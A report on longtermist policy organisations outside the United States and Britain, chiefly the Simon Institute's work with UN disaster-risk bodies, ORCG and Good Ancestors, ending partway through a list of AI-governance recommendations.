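# Longtermist policy organisations outside the United States and the United Kingdom

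## What these organisations are and why they work outside the United States and Britain

Longtermist policy organisations are small non-profit groups that try to get governments to give more weight to the distant future, chiefly by lowering the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Most of the early ones worked in Britain and the United States. Others have started elsewhere since about 2021, and three of these have the fullest public records. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works with diplomats and officials around the United Nations. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, or Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) works in Spanish-speaking countries. Good Ancestors is an Australian charity that lobbies the government in Canberra.

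### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. This definition follows the philosopher William MacAskill, whom the international development news outlet Devex named as a founder of the idea along with his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. Its appeal comes from the number of people who could live in the future. Suppose a government can cut the chance that humanity dies out this century by one in a million. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If humanity would otherwise go on to produce another ten trillion people, the same cut saves about ten million lives on average, more than most health programmes could save with the same money. Critics object that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in such a risk or know how many people will live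 in the future. Devex also reported a worry that longtermism, taken to its extreme, could erode the rights of people alive today for the sake of an imagined future.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered virus, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category. ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines it as a risk that could do serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, and gives a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war as examples. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The distinction matters politically because people can want protection against eruptions and pandemics without holding any view about the distant future.

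Politicians talked about the future long before philosophers coined the word longtermism. The preamble of the 1945 UN Charter includes the aim of saving "succeeding generations from the scourge of war", and UN officials told Devex that hundreds of General Assembly resolutions express a similar concern. People who use this older language of "future generations" ask governments to consider later people alongside everyone else. They seldom rank later people's claims above those of the living or look more than a few decades ahead. When the UN Secretary-General proposed a Futures Lab in 2021, one UN official stressed that its planning horizon was five to ten years, not thousands or millions. Longtermists make a stronger claim for the priority of future people and usually consider a far longer period, so they focus more often on extinction and irreversible loss than on pensions, public debt or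 the state of rivers. The distinction is blurred, however, because Devex found people using "longtermism" for anything from five years to millions, with little agreement on how much weight future people should get relative to present ones.

Most of these groups drew founders, staff or money from effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing the most good with given resources. The founders of the Simon Institute, Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, for example, had set up the movement's Geneva branch in 2015 and spent three years on policy research there before the institute opened. Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how much extra effort would help, and how many people already work on it, and they favour large problems that few others have taken up. The movement first became known for its attention to evidence about which charities work best. Many of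 its members later concluded, on reasoning like the arithmetic above, that preventing catastrophe does more good than most other uses of money. The movement's reputation suffered in late 2022, when US prosecutors charged one of its wealthiest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, with defrauding investors.

### Which groups count

Many organisations care about the future, so this report counts a group as longtermist only if a founder's statement, a funder's description or the group's own documents tie it to longtermism. The evidence has to include more than a group's public website, because groups write differently for different readers. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) told fellow effective altruists that the institute's website was meant for policymakers, and that the institute would use longtermist branding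 but avoid effective altruist branding, partly to protect reputations.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance meets every criterion. Its founders wrote that building up the organisation would let them "advance longtermism". A year later, the institute described its work as a link between science and policy "for longtermist engagement with the UN system". EA Funds, which operates within the effective altruism movement, appeals to the value of the long-term future on its donation page for the institute, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

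Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, sometimes describes itself in longtermist terms. *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission to an Australian government consultation on cyber security, introduces it as "dedicated to improving the long-term future of humanity". In its *Donation FAQs*, the charity includes itself among those "tackling existential risks, protecting future generations", and explains that Australian tax law gives no deduction for gifts to such charities. Its main site puts the Australian community first and mentions future generations as one group that this century's problems could affect.

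ORCG is the borderline case. It defines its task in terms of global catastrophic risk, a concern that doesn't require longtermism. It belongs in this report more for its origins and outlook than for any declared doctrine. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) presented the group to effective altruists and asked them for donations. ORCG's theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to the result it wants, opens with the claim that humanity is passing through a critical phase of its history, an idea that Ord's book *The Precipice* made familiar among longtermists. Someone who read only ORCG's reports might take it for a disaster-preparedness institute.

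Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future does not count as a longtermist organisation. The Finnish parliament set it up in 1993, more than twenty years before anyone spoke of longtermism, and it is a public body that answers to voters. The future generations commissioner in Wales is inside the United Kingdom, and the post also belongs to an older tradition of asking public bodies to weigh the interests of later people. Use of the word "longtermism" does not settle the matter either way. Utrecht University's *What makes an institution capable of acting for the long-term future?* introduces a programme called Longtermism and Institutional Change, which starts from humanity's poor care of the biosphere and studies how institutions in general can learn to think ahead. Its concerns are rather different from MacAskill's. Contact with longtermists does not make an institution longtermist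 either. Ord has advised the UN, but its officials have taken pains to keep their distance from effective altruism.

### Why work elsewhere

Stauffer and Seifert gave two reasons in 2021, and the argument needs both. The first is economic. They called the reduction of global catastrophic risk a "transgenerational global public good", borrowing the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Such goods tend to be undersupplied. Suppose a programme to prevent pandemics costs $100 million and is worth $5 billion to the people now alive, spread evenly over the world. A country with 1% of the world's population would pay $100 million for a benefit to itself of $50 million, so a government that looks only to its own citizens will refuse. If fifty countries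 of that size split the bill, each pays $2 million for the same $50 million, and all of them should agree, but somebody has to arrange the split. The problem is worse when the good is transgenerational, since most of those who would benefit are not yet born and can neither vote nor contribute.

The other reason they gave was that existing longtermist policy organisations dealt with national policy in the United States or Britain, and only marginally with the EU. The two groups they thought closest to their own approach were both British, one of them a cross-party group in Parliament. Effective altruists look for problems that others neglect, so they see a lack of existing work in a place as a reason to start there. The first organisation to brief diplomats in Geneva on extinction risk, for example, may achieve more than the tenth to do the same in Washington.

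They also gave practical reasons for working in Geneva. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, arise from dealings between states, and others, such as pandemics, require states to monitor and respond together. Nearly every government keeps a mission in Geneva, so work there can reach national governments indirectly, and they thought national security concerns constrained people working at national level. They had also lived in the city since 2014 and knew people there. Such personal ties probably explain a good deal about where small organisations begin.

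The public-good argument supports action through the UN more naturally than action by any one government. It explains why a single country will underspend on prevention, which is a problem for a group that wants to persuade one country to spend more. ORCG's theory of change addresses this problem by separating prevention from preparation. Most of these risks can start anywhere, so countries have to work on prevention together. But no country or region can protect all of humanity, so each must be ready to protect its own citizens if a catastrophe happens. Such preparation is much closer to an ordinary national good, because a country's emergency food plan feeds mainly the people who paid for it. ORCG adds that several Spanish-speaking countries are well placed to reduce particular risks. For example, its forerunner, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, said that tropical countries in Latin America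 could secure food supplies in a nuclear winter (the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities might cause), and that Spain could serve as a testing ground for AI regulation in Europe.

The case for working in many countries is even stronger for risks such as mail-order DNA, where protection is only as good as the most careless participant. *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a release quoting the head of Good Ancestors, reports that more than 120 experts, parliamentarians and members of the public wrote to Australia's agriculture minister in May 2026. They asked her to block imports of synthetic DNA from suppliers that do not screen orders for dangerous sequences. The United States, New Zealand, the EU and Britain were each moving towards screening rules. If one country has no such rule, an attacker can order there, so an Australian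 rule would also protect people in other countries.

A serious objection is that longtermists may have gathered in Washington and London because power sits there. The United States and Britain have nuclear weapons, and the United States has most of the leading AI companies, while Australia, Colombia and Switzerland have neither. The fact that few people work on a problem in a given place does not show that extra work there would be useful. Stauffer and Seifert argued that it would be in Geneva, because international law, norms and standards shape what national governments do, including those of large countries. The weakest part of this argument is that it is unclear how much they do so in fields that great powers treat as matters of security, and arguments about public goods cannot settle that.

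### The groups compared

The last column of the table gives each group's latest confirmed activity. An older date does not mean that the group has closed.

| Group | Seat or region | Founded | Audience | Main subject | Latest confirmed activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | 2021 | Diplomats and civil servants around the UN | Frontier AI since 2023; before that, global catastrophic risk in general | 2025: advice on the design of the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI |
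| ORCG | Spain and Latin America | 2023 | Decision-makers in Spanish-speaking countries | AI, biological risk, food supply after a catastrophe | 2024: work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and on biosecurity needs in Latin America |
| Good Ancestors | Australia | By 2025 | Australian ministers, departments and official inquiries | AI safety, with some work on pandemics and other disasters | May 2026: campaign for screening of imported DNA |

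The Simon Institute's entries come from *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, its listing in Digital Watch's directory of digital-policy organisations, and the founders' own post confirms the location and year. ORCG dates its start to February 2023, but its forerunner had already run a pilot programme in Spain and signed a collaboration agreement with Madrid city hall. ORCG's activity in the last column comes from its review of 2024 and its funding page. The year for Good Ancestors is only an upper limit. The charity's submission of August 2025 refers to AI policy work going back to its creation, so it must have been founded earlier. Good Ancestors says about 80% of its effort goes to AI safety. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

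These groups, and others like them in Europe and New Zealand, have used four strategies. The Simon Institute works through the UN. ORCG has mostly treated catastrophe as a task for the agencies that already handle earthquakes and floods. Good Ancestors appeals to Australia's national interest and looks for a policy window, a period in which a government is unusually open to a proposal. Several groups, including ORCG, have tried to shape European AI law. People who know the field disagree about whether it is wise to speak openly of longtermism to officials who may find it strange or suspect. They also disagree about whether evidence or funders led organisations founded to deal with many kinds of catastrophe to spend most of their time on AI. The hardest dispute is over whether any government has acted differently because of these groups.

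## The Simon Institute and the UN's disaster work

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance aims to influence the international system first and counts on national governments to follow. In 2022 it told effective altruists that helping to create "global reference frameworks" would make other longtermists' national work easier. For example, a passage about existential risk in one UN document can give sympathetic officials in dozens of countries a respectable reason to raise the subject at home.

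### The theory of change

Stauffer and Seifert founded the institute in March 2021 to help civilisation flourish over the long term. They argued that this requires humanity to foresee and reduce global catastrophic risks and to build systems that can survive shocks. They chose to work through policymaking, in national governments and international organisations, because they saw it as the most influential way in which people deliberately coordinate around their values. They identified four improvements that would make policymaking fit for the job: public narratives that include future generations, institutions that take those generations' interests into account, policy agendas that cover very unlikely but very destructive events ("tail risks"), and decision-makers who use evidence well, cope with uncertainty and resist groupthink. The institute works on the last of these to build the capacity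 for the other three.

The argument depends mostly on that final step. The founders named the institute after Herbert Simon, the social scientist who formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited mental capacity. On this view, officials neglect extreme risks partly because they lack the time and tools to think about them. The institute's first year gave the idea some support. Many of the policy people it met understood distributions of risk even less than it had expected, and asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much of what was already happening seemed dangerous. But an official who learns to handle uncertainty better may only serve her own government's present interests more skilfully, because better reasoning does not by itself make anyone care about people who will live in 2300. New narratives and institutions would have to create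 that concern, and the founders put those later in the chain.

Geneva suited the plan. Stauffer and Seifert estimated that more people come to the city each year for policy events than live in it, about 300,000. Its foundations hold some $17 billion, most of it reserved for the area and almost impossible to get from outside. Brussels was the obvious alternative, since Stauffer had advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and both founders knew people who worked between science and EU policy. They said only that they expected to support similar efforts there if the institute proved useful. The drawback of Geneva is that much of what it produces is advice, norms and agreements without penalties, while the EU passes laws that bind companies and governments.

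They also decided to make no policy recommendations and run no campaigns for the foreseeable future. They argued that public attention can shift a political agenda but can easily backfire on a group too small to handle it. A year later the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance gave the further reason that longtermists broadly agreed they were short of robust policy ideas, especially for the international level. Its staff thought the most likely harm was that a badly framed event would confuse an important concept or put off allies.

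The institute worked as a go-between. Research centres in Cambridge and Oxford already produced plenty of information about catastrophic risks, and diplomats had more information than they had time to read. The institute explained UN procedure to the researchers and introduced them to the diplomats who dealt with the subject. The founders thought this would especially help officials who privately shared their concerns, whom they called "inside activists". Office politics or career worries may stop such an official from raising a new subject, but she can join a discussion that outsiders have started. The founders also thought that policy windows open rarely and that it takes an established network to use them, so a group should build the network before it knows what it will ask for.

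They gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to show results. After that the governing board would judge the institute, and Seifert told a reader that the board had full power to end it. The founders listed five signs of success:

- policymakers who use the institute's tools and insights in their work;
- policymakers who better understand catastrophic risk and longtermism;
- longtermists who better understand international policymaking;
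- people with improved career plans;
- research that can pass peer review.

None of these is a change in policy. That fits a plan to build capacity first, but it made the test fairly easy to pass. The board members who judged the work were also close to it. They included the heads of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer had a job, and both bodies became the institute's partners.

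### The first year

In its review of its first twelve months, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance counted 18 events, 504 attendees, 14 published texts and a database of 270 contacts. It had also accepted 66 people into a network on long-term governance. This was a lot of activity for two people, of whom only Seifert worked full-time and Stauffer gave at most 60% of his time. The figures are weaker evidence of contact with diplomats. Events averaged 28 attendees, and five of the ten talks listed were for effective altruist groups or for research centres that already studied existential risk or longtermism. Most of the others were academic. One journal accepted a paper after major revisions, and two others rejected papers.

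The pandemic was part of the reason. UN meetings moved online in 2021, and the institute's long in-person sessions did not fit the shorter slots. It had also designed a three-hour table-top exercise in which players govern an outbreak of an engineered disease, but many diplomats would have needed security clearance to take part. Because its audience could not easily come to it, the institute concluded that it would have to work in vetted settings, such as national missions and their training programmes. The Swiss government was more accessible, and its foreign ministry's directorate of international law agreed to work with the institute on existential risk.

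A two-day online workshop mattered most for what came later. Clarissa Rios Rojas, of the Cambridge centre, asked the institute to help design it as part of the centre's effort to build a lasting link between science and policy on global catastrophic risk. About thirty people took part, half of them researchers on existential risk and half risk managers in international organisations, mainly in disarmament and disaster reduction. Afterwards the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, said that they wanted to understand catastrophic risks better. Both later published with the institute.

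The institute's other early work included events around the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. In the summer of 2021 it brought Lalitha Sundaram, also of the Cambridge centre, to speak on catastrophic biological risks alongside a meeting of the treaty's experts. Few people came, because of COVID-19 restrictions and because the UN's Geneva headquarters was unavailable, but the treaty's small support unit welcomed the attention to the issue. In November, biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute travelled to the annual meeting of member states, and the Simon Institute arranged lunches and a dinner where they met senior people from national delegations and international organisations. According to the Simon Institute, the researchers gained most, because the diplomats shared personal opinions and inside information over dinner.

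A commenter on the review doubted that the UN mattered enough to justify this work, noting that the United States and Russia had negotiated New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, outside the UN, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. The commenter still thought the institute worth funding as a gamble. The objection is strong for arms control, where great powers prefer to deal with each other directly, but weaker for disaster reduction, where the UN has a permanent office and an agreement that governments meet regularly to discuss.

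### The way into the Sendai Framework

Governments adopted that agreement, the Sendai Framework, in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015, and it runs until 2030. *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), a record by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on UN negotiations, traces it back to agreements of 1994 and 2005. The framework is not binding, and its seven targets include fewer deaths and smaller economic losses. In 2015 governments also widened its scope to include man-made, technological and biological hazards as well as natural ones.

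The wider scope gave the institute its opening. UN offices work within mandates set by member states, so an outsider who wants an office to take up a new subject does best to show that its mandate already covers it. Disaster officials were also a promising audience because people who plan for earthquakes are used to discussing things that go badly wrong. The institute had found that each UN agency and convention describes the world in its own terms, such as security, human rights, sustainability or development. Talk of existential risk put off optimistic officials who wanted to concentrate on progress.

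The Swiss government invited Stauffer to be a youth delegate on disaster risk reduction, and in May 2022 he attended the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction in Bali, the profession's main international gathering. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance puts attendance that year at 3,000 in person and 1,500 online. Stauffer made two statements on risks from emerging technologies. UNDRR then asked the institute for a study to feed into the midterm review of the framework, in which governments and others took stock halfway to 2030.

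The result was UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page study of AI and biotechnology. The institute argued that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits, but that this no longer holds because technology now changes faster than the people who govern risk can adapt. It pointed to unintended effects, accidents and misuse, and concluded that a worst case on a global scale is increasingly likely. The most important claim for the UN was that existential risk and technological hazards both fall within the scope of the Sendai Framework. Technological hazards clearly do, since governments included them in 2015. The inclusion of existential risk is an inference. An event that destroyed civilisation would certainly be a disaster, but the governments that negotiated the framework were mainly thinking of floods, earthquakes and industrial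 accidents.

The study also set out 30 strategies for governing the two technologies. These are hard to distinguish from recommendations, which the founders had said they would not make. UNDRR's request may explain the change. The institute had always meant to work inside other organisations' projects, and advice that a UN office has asked for is less likely to look like lobbying.

### What the UN took up

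According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, UNDRR's *Report of the Midterm Review of the Implementation of the Sendai Framework* refers to the study several times and takes up its subjects, mentioning existential risk, risks from advanced AI, and uses of synthetic biology that can do both good and harm. Discussions of disaster reduction had commonly left these topics out. The institute's own account of this work names none of the 30 strategies as adopted. Because UNDRR both requested the study and published the review, the references show that one UN office found the study useful, but not that governments agreed with it.

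Governments adopted a political declaration at a meeting in New York in May 2023. IISD summarised it as covering understanding and investing in risk reduction, strengthening governance and preparedness, and "building back better", with closer links to work on climate and biodiversity. The summary does not mention AI or biotechnology. The UN usually settles such texts by consensus, which means any government can try to keep a phrase out and favours wording that everyone has already accepted elsewhere. The institute's appearance at the meeting could not have influenced the declaration, because delegates adopted it on Thursday 18 May and Stauffer spoke the next day.

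According to the official summary of the meeting, "panelists encouraged" the disaster community to use foresight and to "incorporate and advocate for technological risk management approaches". The institute called this a strong message, but the sentence reports the views of invited speakers, including Stauffer, and commits no government to anything. Two years later, the UN's emphasis had not obviously changed. The abstract of the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025) lists climate change, biodiversity loss and inequality as the forces that make disaster risk worse.

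The best evidence on why the idea spread so slowly comes from the institute itself. Its staff ran a text analysis of all the national reports that governments had submitted to the midterm review, and Stauffer told the New York meeting that almost none mentioned technological risk. He took this to mean that governments were failing to carry out their 2015 agreement to deal with such hazards, and so needed no new treaty or process. The finding also shows how little demand there was from governments. UNDRR serves its member states, and it can publish a study on AI without their asking, but it will struggle to make AI a priority when hardly any of them bring it up.

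### India's question

Stauffer spoke on a panel about using foresight to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030. The panel's title is typical of the UN, where most members are developing countries and a new subject is better received if it relates to development. The institute had adapted to this by subtitling its study "Advancing risk informed development", and Stauffer told the panel that risk reduction and development belong together.

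Duncan Cass-Beggs, a foresight specialist from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, argued that a disaster office should take an interest in AI. He said no part of government or the UN is clearly responsible for the subject, and the departments closest to it usually want to promote the technology. He wanted the disaster community to insist on accountability from AI developers, and he thought a global coalition might have to put pressure on the leading AI powers.

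Stauffer made five proposals, which the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance published in full. He asked for more attention to technological risk, better coordination under the existing framework, and more prevention. Research, he said, finds that democracies, autocracies and international organisations all change their budgets only after disasters. He also wanted companies involved, since most technological risk starts with them, and pointed to the International Labour Organization as a model. Above all, he said, poorer countries must take part in the discussion, and work on AI risk must go together with closing the gap in access to digital technology.

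India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, accepted that AI carries risks but questioned the tone. "Do we want to create a fear that it can destroy the whole world", he asked, or should governments try to encourage the technology? He said nuclear energy had provoked a similar debate, and that the internet had transformed development but also brought cyber attacks. According to IISD, India also asked whether too much attention to risk might close off opportunities for development. Stauffer answered that risks and opportunities should not be seen as a trade-off, and Cass-Beggs said governments should look at both at once.

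Those answers were too quick. Safety tests and limits on dangerous uses take money and time, and a government that is more hopeful than fearful about AI will think they slow growth. Stauffer had a better reply in his own speech: technological risks often originate in rich countries, but every country is exposed to them. A state without a large AI industry bears little of the direct cost of strict rules on foreign developers, though it may have to wait longer for their products. Stauffer's argument therefore appeals to such a state's interests, even if it doesn't share others' fears about AI.

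Mishra's doubt also fitted a meeting where most delegates had come to talk about storms, early warnings and money. Mozambique's environment minister described 11 cyclones since 2015, and a Caribbean envoy said $100 billion a year was needed to build resilience. None of the 18 topics at the meeting's side forum concerned AI or biotechnology. When the floor opened on Stauffer's panel, the delegates of China and Mexico talked about data, risk communication and cooperation, and India's government was the only one IISD recorded as discussing AI.

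### The hazards briefing note

The institute's fullest work with UNDRR, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), appeared four months later. It tried to identify which known hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. Jenty Kirsch-Wood works for UNDRR, and the other authors included Seifert, Sundaram and a member of the International Science Council. The paper cites the Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, which had called for an effort to define and identify extreme risks, so the project answered a UN request.

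Longtermists usually define a catastrophe by its outcome, such as extinction. Disaster specialists break a risk into a hazard (something that can do damage), the people and property exposed to it, and the vulnerability that makes them more likely to suffer. The note used the second approach to study how an event grows. It kept a threshold from the first, and counted an event as a global catastrophe if it could kill at least 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, or change humanity's future course. COVID-19 had killed between 6 and 20 million. The note acknowledged that the 10% figure is arbitrary and that other researchers prefer 25%.

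They started with a catalogue of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council had compiled. They reviewed the literature on catastrophic risk, surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR, and held one online consultation before the survey and another after it. They used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated what share of the respondents who gave a view thought it could escalate. All 26 who judged international armed conflict said it could, a score of 100%. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, a score of 49%. They dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the most agreement.

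| Type | Hazards | How the harm could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles high in the atmosphere reflect sunlight, the planet cools and harvests fail |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms | Infections overwhelm hospitals or resist treatment; toxic algae kill fish and contaminate seafood |
| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter; radiation agents; infrastructure disruption; hazards of internet-connected devices | Harvests fail in a nuclear winter and up to 5 billion people could starve; failures in one network bring down others |
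| Social | International armed conflict; environmental degradation from conflict | Wars draw in more states and may turn nuclear; damaged land feeds further conflict |

The ranking measures agreement among respondents, not danger. Harmful algal blooms made the list, although the harms described in the paper, such as dead fish, poisoned shellfish and economic losses, fall far short of 800 million deaths. Asteroid impact did not make the list, although it is one of the paper's examples of something that could cause extinction directly. Some scores also rest on few answers. The list is better evidence of what disaster specialists think could spread than of what could end civilisation.

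Respondents also named climate change and AI as drivers of risk, neither of which had its own entry in the catalogue. The note described climate change as an amplifier because it worsens many other hazards. It described AI as a transformative process that could raise the danger of war, engineered disease and cyber attack, and also as an existential risk in itself. It suggested that UNDRR and the Council consider both in the catalogue's next update. The proposal was modest, but disaster agencies draw on such lists when they decide what to plan for. The institute paid for the literature review and the survey, as the note discloses, and its founders were among the authors. The prominence of AI should therefore be treated with some caution, though the respondents came from UNDRR's own circles.

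From the list, Stauffer and colleagues drew ten features that escalating hazards share. They matched each feature to a weakness in government and illustrated it with a past disaster. Fast-growing hazards catch governments unprepared, as Ebola did in West Africa from 2014, when it killed more than 11,000 people after a slow international response. Technological hazards develop faster than the rules for them. In 2011 two laboratories made bird flu more transmissible between mammals, and the argument over whether they should have done so came after the experiments. Stauffer and colleagues conceded that none of their historical cases was a global catastrophe.

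They mainly advised governments to prepare for the hazards that could escalate furthest, whereas risk assessments usually favour the most likely and frequent ones. The note puts the chance of a large volcanic eruption, for example, at 1 in 6 per century, or less than 1% over a four-year term of office. A minister who ranks dangers by likelihood would overlook it, yet such an eruption could cut the food supply of between 1 and 2.9 billion people. They also urged researchers to look for "circuit-breakers", actions that could stop a disaster while it is still growing, and argued that planning for realistic worst cases makes a country more resilient to every disaster, including ordinary ones.

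The last claim is the most doubtful. Hospitals and communication systems that could withstand a severe pandemic would help in a milder one, but measures against nuclear winter do little for a town that floods every spring. Yemen's delegate had complained at the New York meeting that smaller disasters also do great damage but often go unnoticed. A country facing such disasters could reasonably argue that it should spend any additional money on flood barriers.

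Although the UN's disaster office published the note, Stauffer and colleagues thought that central parts of government would probably have to deal with global catastrophic risks, to avoid further burdening emergency and disaster authorities. Many of those authorities are already stretched, and few could regulate an AI company or a virus laboratory. Stauffer and colleagues also recommended instruments to build capacity in countries with weak institutions, but did not say who should pay for them.

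## From future generations to AI at the United Nations

The Simon Institute's disaster work was part of a larger plan. In September 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, which set out what he wanted the UN to do during his second term. The institute built its strategy for the following years around this document, and treated its study for the Sendai review and its note on escalating hazards as ways to influence a global risk report that Guterres had proposed.

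### What Guterres proposed

Member states had asked Guterres for the report in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary. He wrote it during COVID-19 and used the pandemic to argue that governments should prepare for worse. He argued that when countries fail to provide a global public good, they get its opposite, a danger they all share. He considered some of these dangers existential and wrote that the first arose in the nuclear age, when humanity gained the power to cause its own extinction. His other examples were a biological attack, a cyber attack on vital infrastructure, a fast-moving environmental disaster, and technology "unconstrained by effective ethical and regulatory frameworks".

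Guterres did not use the term "existential risk" consistently. Elsewhere in the report he applied it to large-scale disinformation, though it is hard to see how disinformation alone could end humanity or permanently ruin it. He also wrote mostly about the 10.9 billion people expected to be born by 2100, a short horizon for a longtermist. But he did distinguish future generations from young people alive today, a distinction Toby Ord had stressed when Guterres's staff consulted him.

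Five proposals mattered most to longtermists:

- a Futures Lab, to assess how major policies would affect later generations and to report on catastrophic risks;
- a special envoy, to speak for the people expected to be born over the coming century;
- a declaration on future generations, to spell out what governments owe them;
- a global risk report every five years, drawing on outside experts;
- an emergency platform, to bring together governments, UN agencies and others during a worldwide crisis of any kind.

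Guterres also suggested that the Trusteeship Council advise on behalf of succeeding generations. This UN organ supervised territories on their way to independence, and has had none to supervise since the last, Palau, became independent in 1994. AI had only a small place in the report. Guterres called for a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology, and listed among its possible subjects regulating AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values". He hoped that governments, which were free to accept, rewrite or ignore any of these proposals, would settle them at a Summit of the Future in 2023.

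### Where the ideas came from

According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, two of the report's concepts, existential risk and intergenerational global public goods, came partly from Ord and from staff of two research and advocacy groups, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. They had personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. The Simon Institute had a stake in this claim, because it was asking effective altruists for money to take advantage of the opportunity. Ord's role as an adviser makes the claim plausible, though other people also contributed to the text.

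Concern for future generations had its own history at the UN. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration that already described the existence of humankind as under threat. Malta had proposed a UN guardian for future generations, and campaigners revived the idea for the Rio+20 summit on sustainable development in 2012. According to the United Nations University, that attempt failed because of concerns about the need to represent states at different levels of development. A government that cannot yet provide its citizens with clean water has reason to be wary of an official who speaks for people not yet born. So longtermists probably added the danger of extinction to a conversation that diplomats had been having for decades.

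### The institute's plan

In *SI OCA Plan* (2022), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance judged 15 of Guterres's 69 proposals directly relevant to its cause. It picked seven targets, including the summit itself and a board of former leaders whom Guterres had asked for advice. Stauffer would work on the board's report as a research fellow of the UN University. The institute had specific aims for each text:

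- The declaration should cover catastrophic risks, and its "future generations" should include people born after 2100.
- The risk report should describe existential risks accurately.
- The Compact should deal with the safety of very advanced AI.

The institute gave a "high" share of its resources to the advisory board and the risk report, a "low to medium" share to the declaration and the Compact, and a "low" share to the envoy. Yet the Compact led to the only new UN bodies that the institute still works on.

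Its staff saw several obstacles. Member states had paid little attention to a 2013 report on the needs of future generations by Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon. UN agencies might see new bodies as rivals. No government had yet championed the agenda, and Russia had already complained that "selected elites" rather than member states might set the summit's programme. The institute also thought failure could do harm, since governments might dilute or stigmatise the idea of existential risk, or use it for other ends.

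The institute planned to make up for the lack of champions by building an alliance of sympathetic states, mainly in the Global South. This was the least developed part of its plan, which listed ways to win diplomatic support as "TBD" for all five of the processes the institute was working on. The institute knew the UN officials drafting the proposals, but governments would decide what survived.

### The replies to the policy briefs

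In 2023 Guterres published a series of policy briefs to turn his ideas into proposals that governments could negotiate. By then governments had moved the summit to September 2024. The Simon Institute replied to the briefs on future generations, the emergency platform and the digital compact, and ORCG collaborated on all three replies (Torres, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*).

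The first brief, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), developed the proposals for an envoy and a declaration. Malou Estier replied for the institute in August with *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (2023). A machine-written abstract of her reply lists three practical steps, which are appointing the envoy, adopting the declaration, and making the Futures Lab more ambitious. She also linked future generations to sustainable development, and argued that the international system must prevent global shocks and existential catastrophes to protect their welfare. Like the development theme of the Sendai study, this link makes the case easier to accept but less distinctive, since any government can say that its development plan already serves future generations.

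In the brief on the emergency platform, Guterres had ruled out a permanent body. The United Nations summary describes the platform as a set of protocols to activate when needed. For example, if another pandemic disrupted food and fuel supplies, the Secretary-General might activate the protocols so that governments, lenders and UN agencies could meet in one place rather than several. The Stimson Center (2024), a think tank in Washington, traces the demand for such coordination to COVID-19, the rise in living costs and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also notes that others wanted a different kind of UN reform, to correct injustices in how the organisation works. A government that feels under-represented at the UN has little reason to give UN officials more power in a crisis. The platform had not been among the seven targets in the institute's 2022 plan.

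The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance also sent its own proposals for the Compact, which mark its turn from future generations to AI. In *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the institute said it had read the other submissions received by 31 January 2023 and tried to add what they lacked. It focused on foundation models, large AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT that can do many different tasks. The institute wrote that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them, cannot predict which abilities will appear when they add computing power, and cannot explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

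The terms "existential risk" and "future generations" appear nowhere in the submission. Its main argument is that bias, surveillance, misinformation and loss of human control over AI have common causes: developers answer to nobody, and nobody can see inside the models. People who worry about discrimination now and people who worry about control later can therefore support the same measures. The institute recommended four:

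- scholarships for experts from poorer countries to work at leading AI centres, and forecasters at the UN who study where AI is heading;
- an international forum for bodies that audit AI systems, modelled on one that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear regulators;
- public sharing of AI incidents, with common standards for reporting them and protection for whistleblowers;
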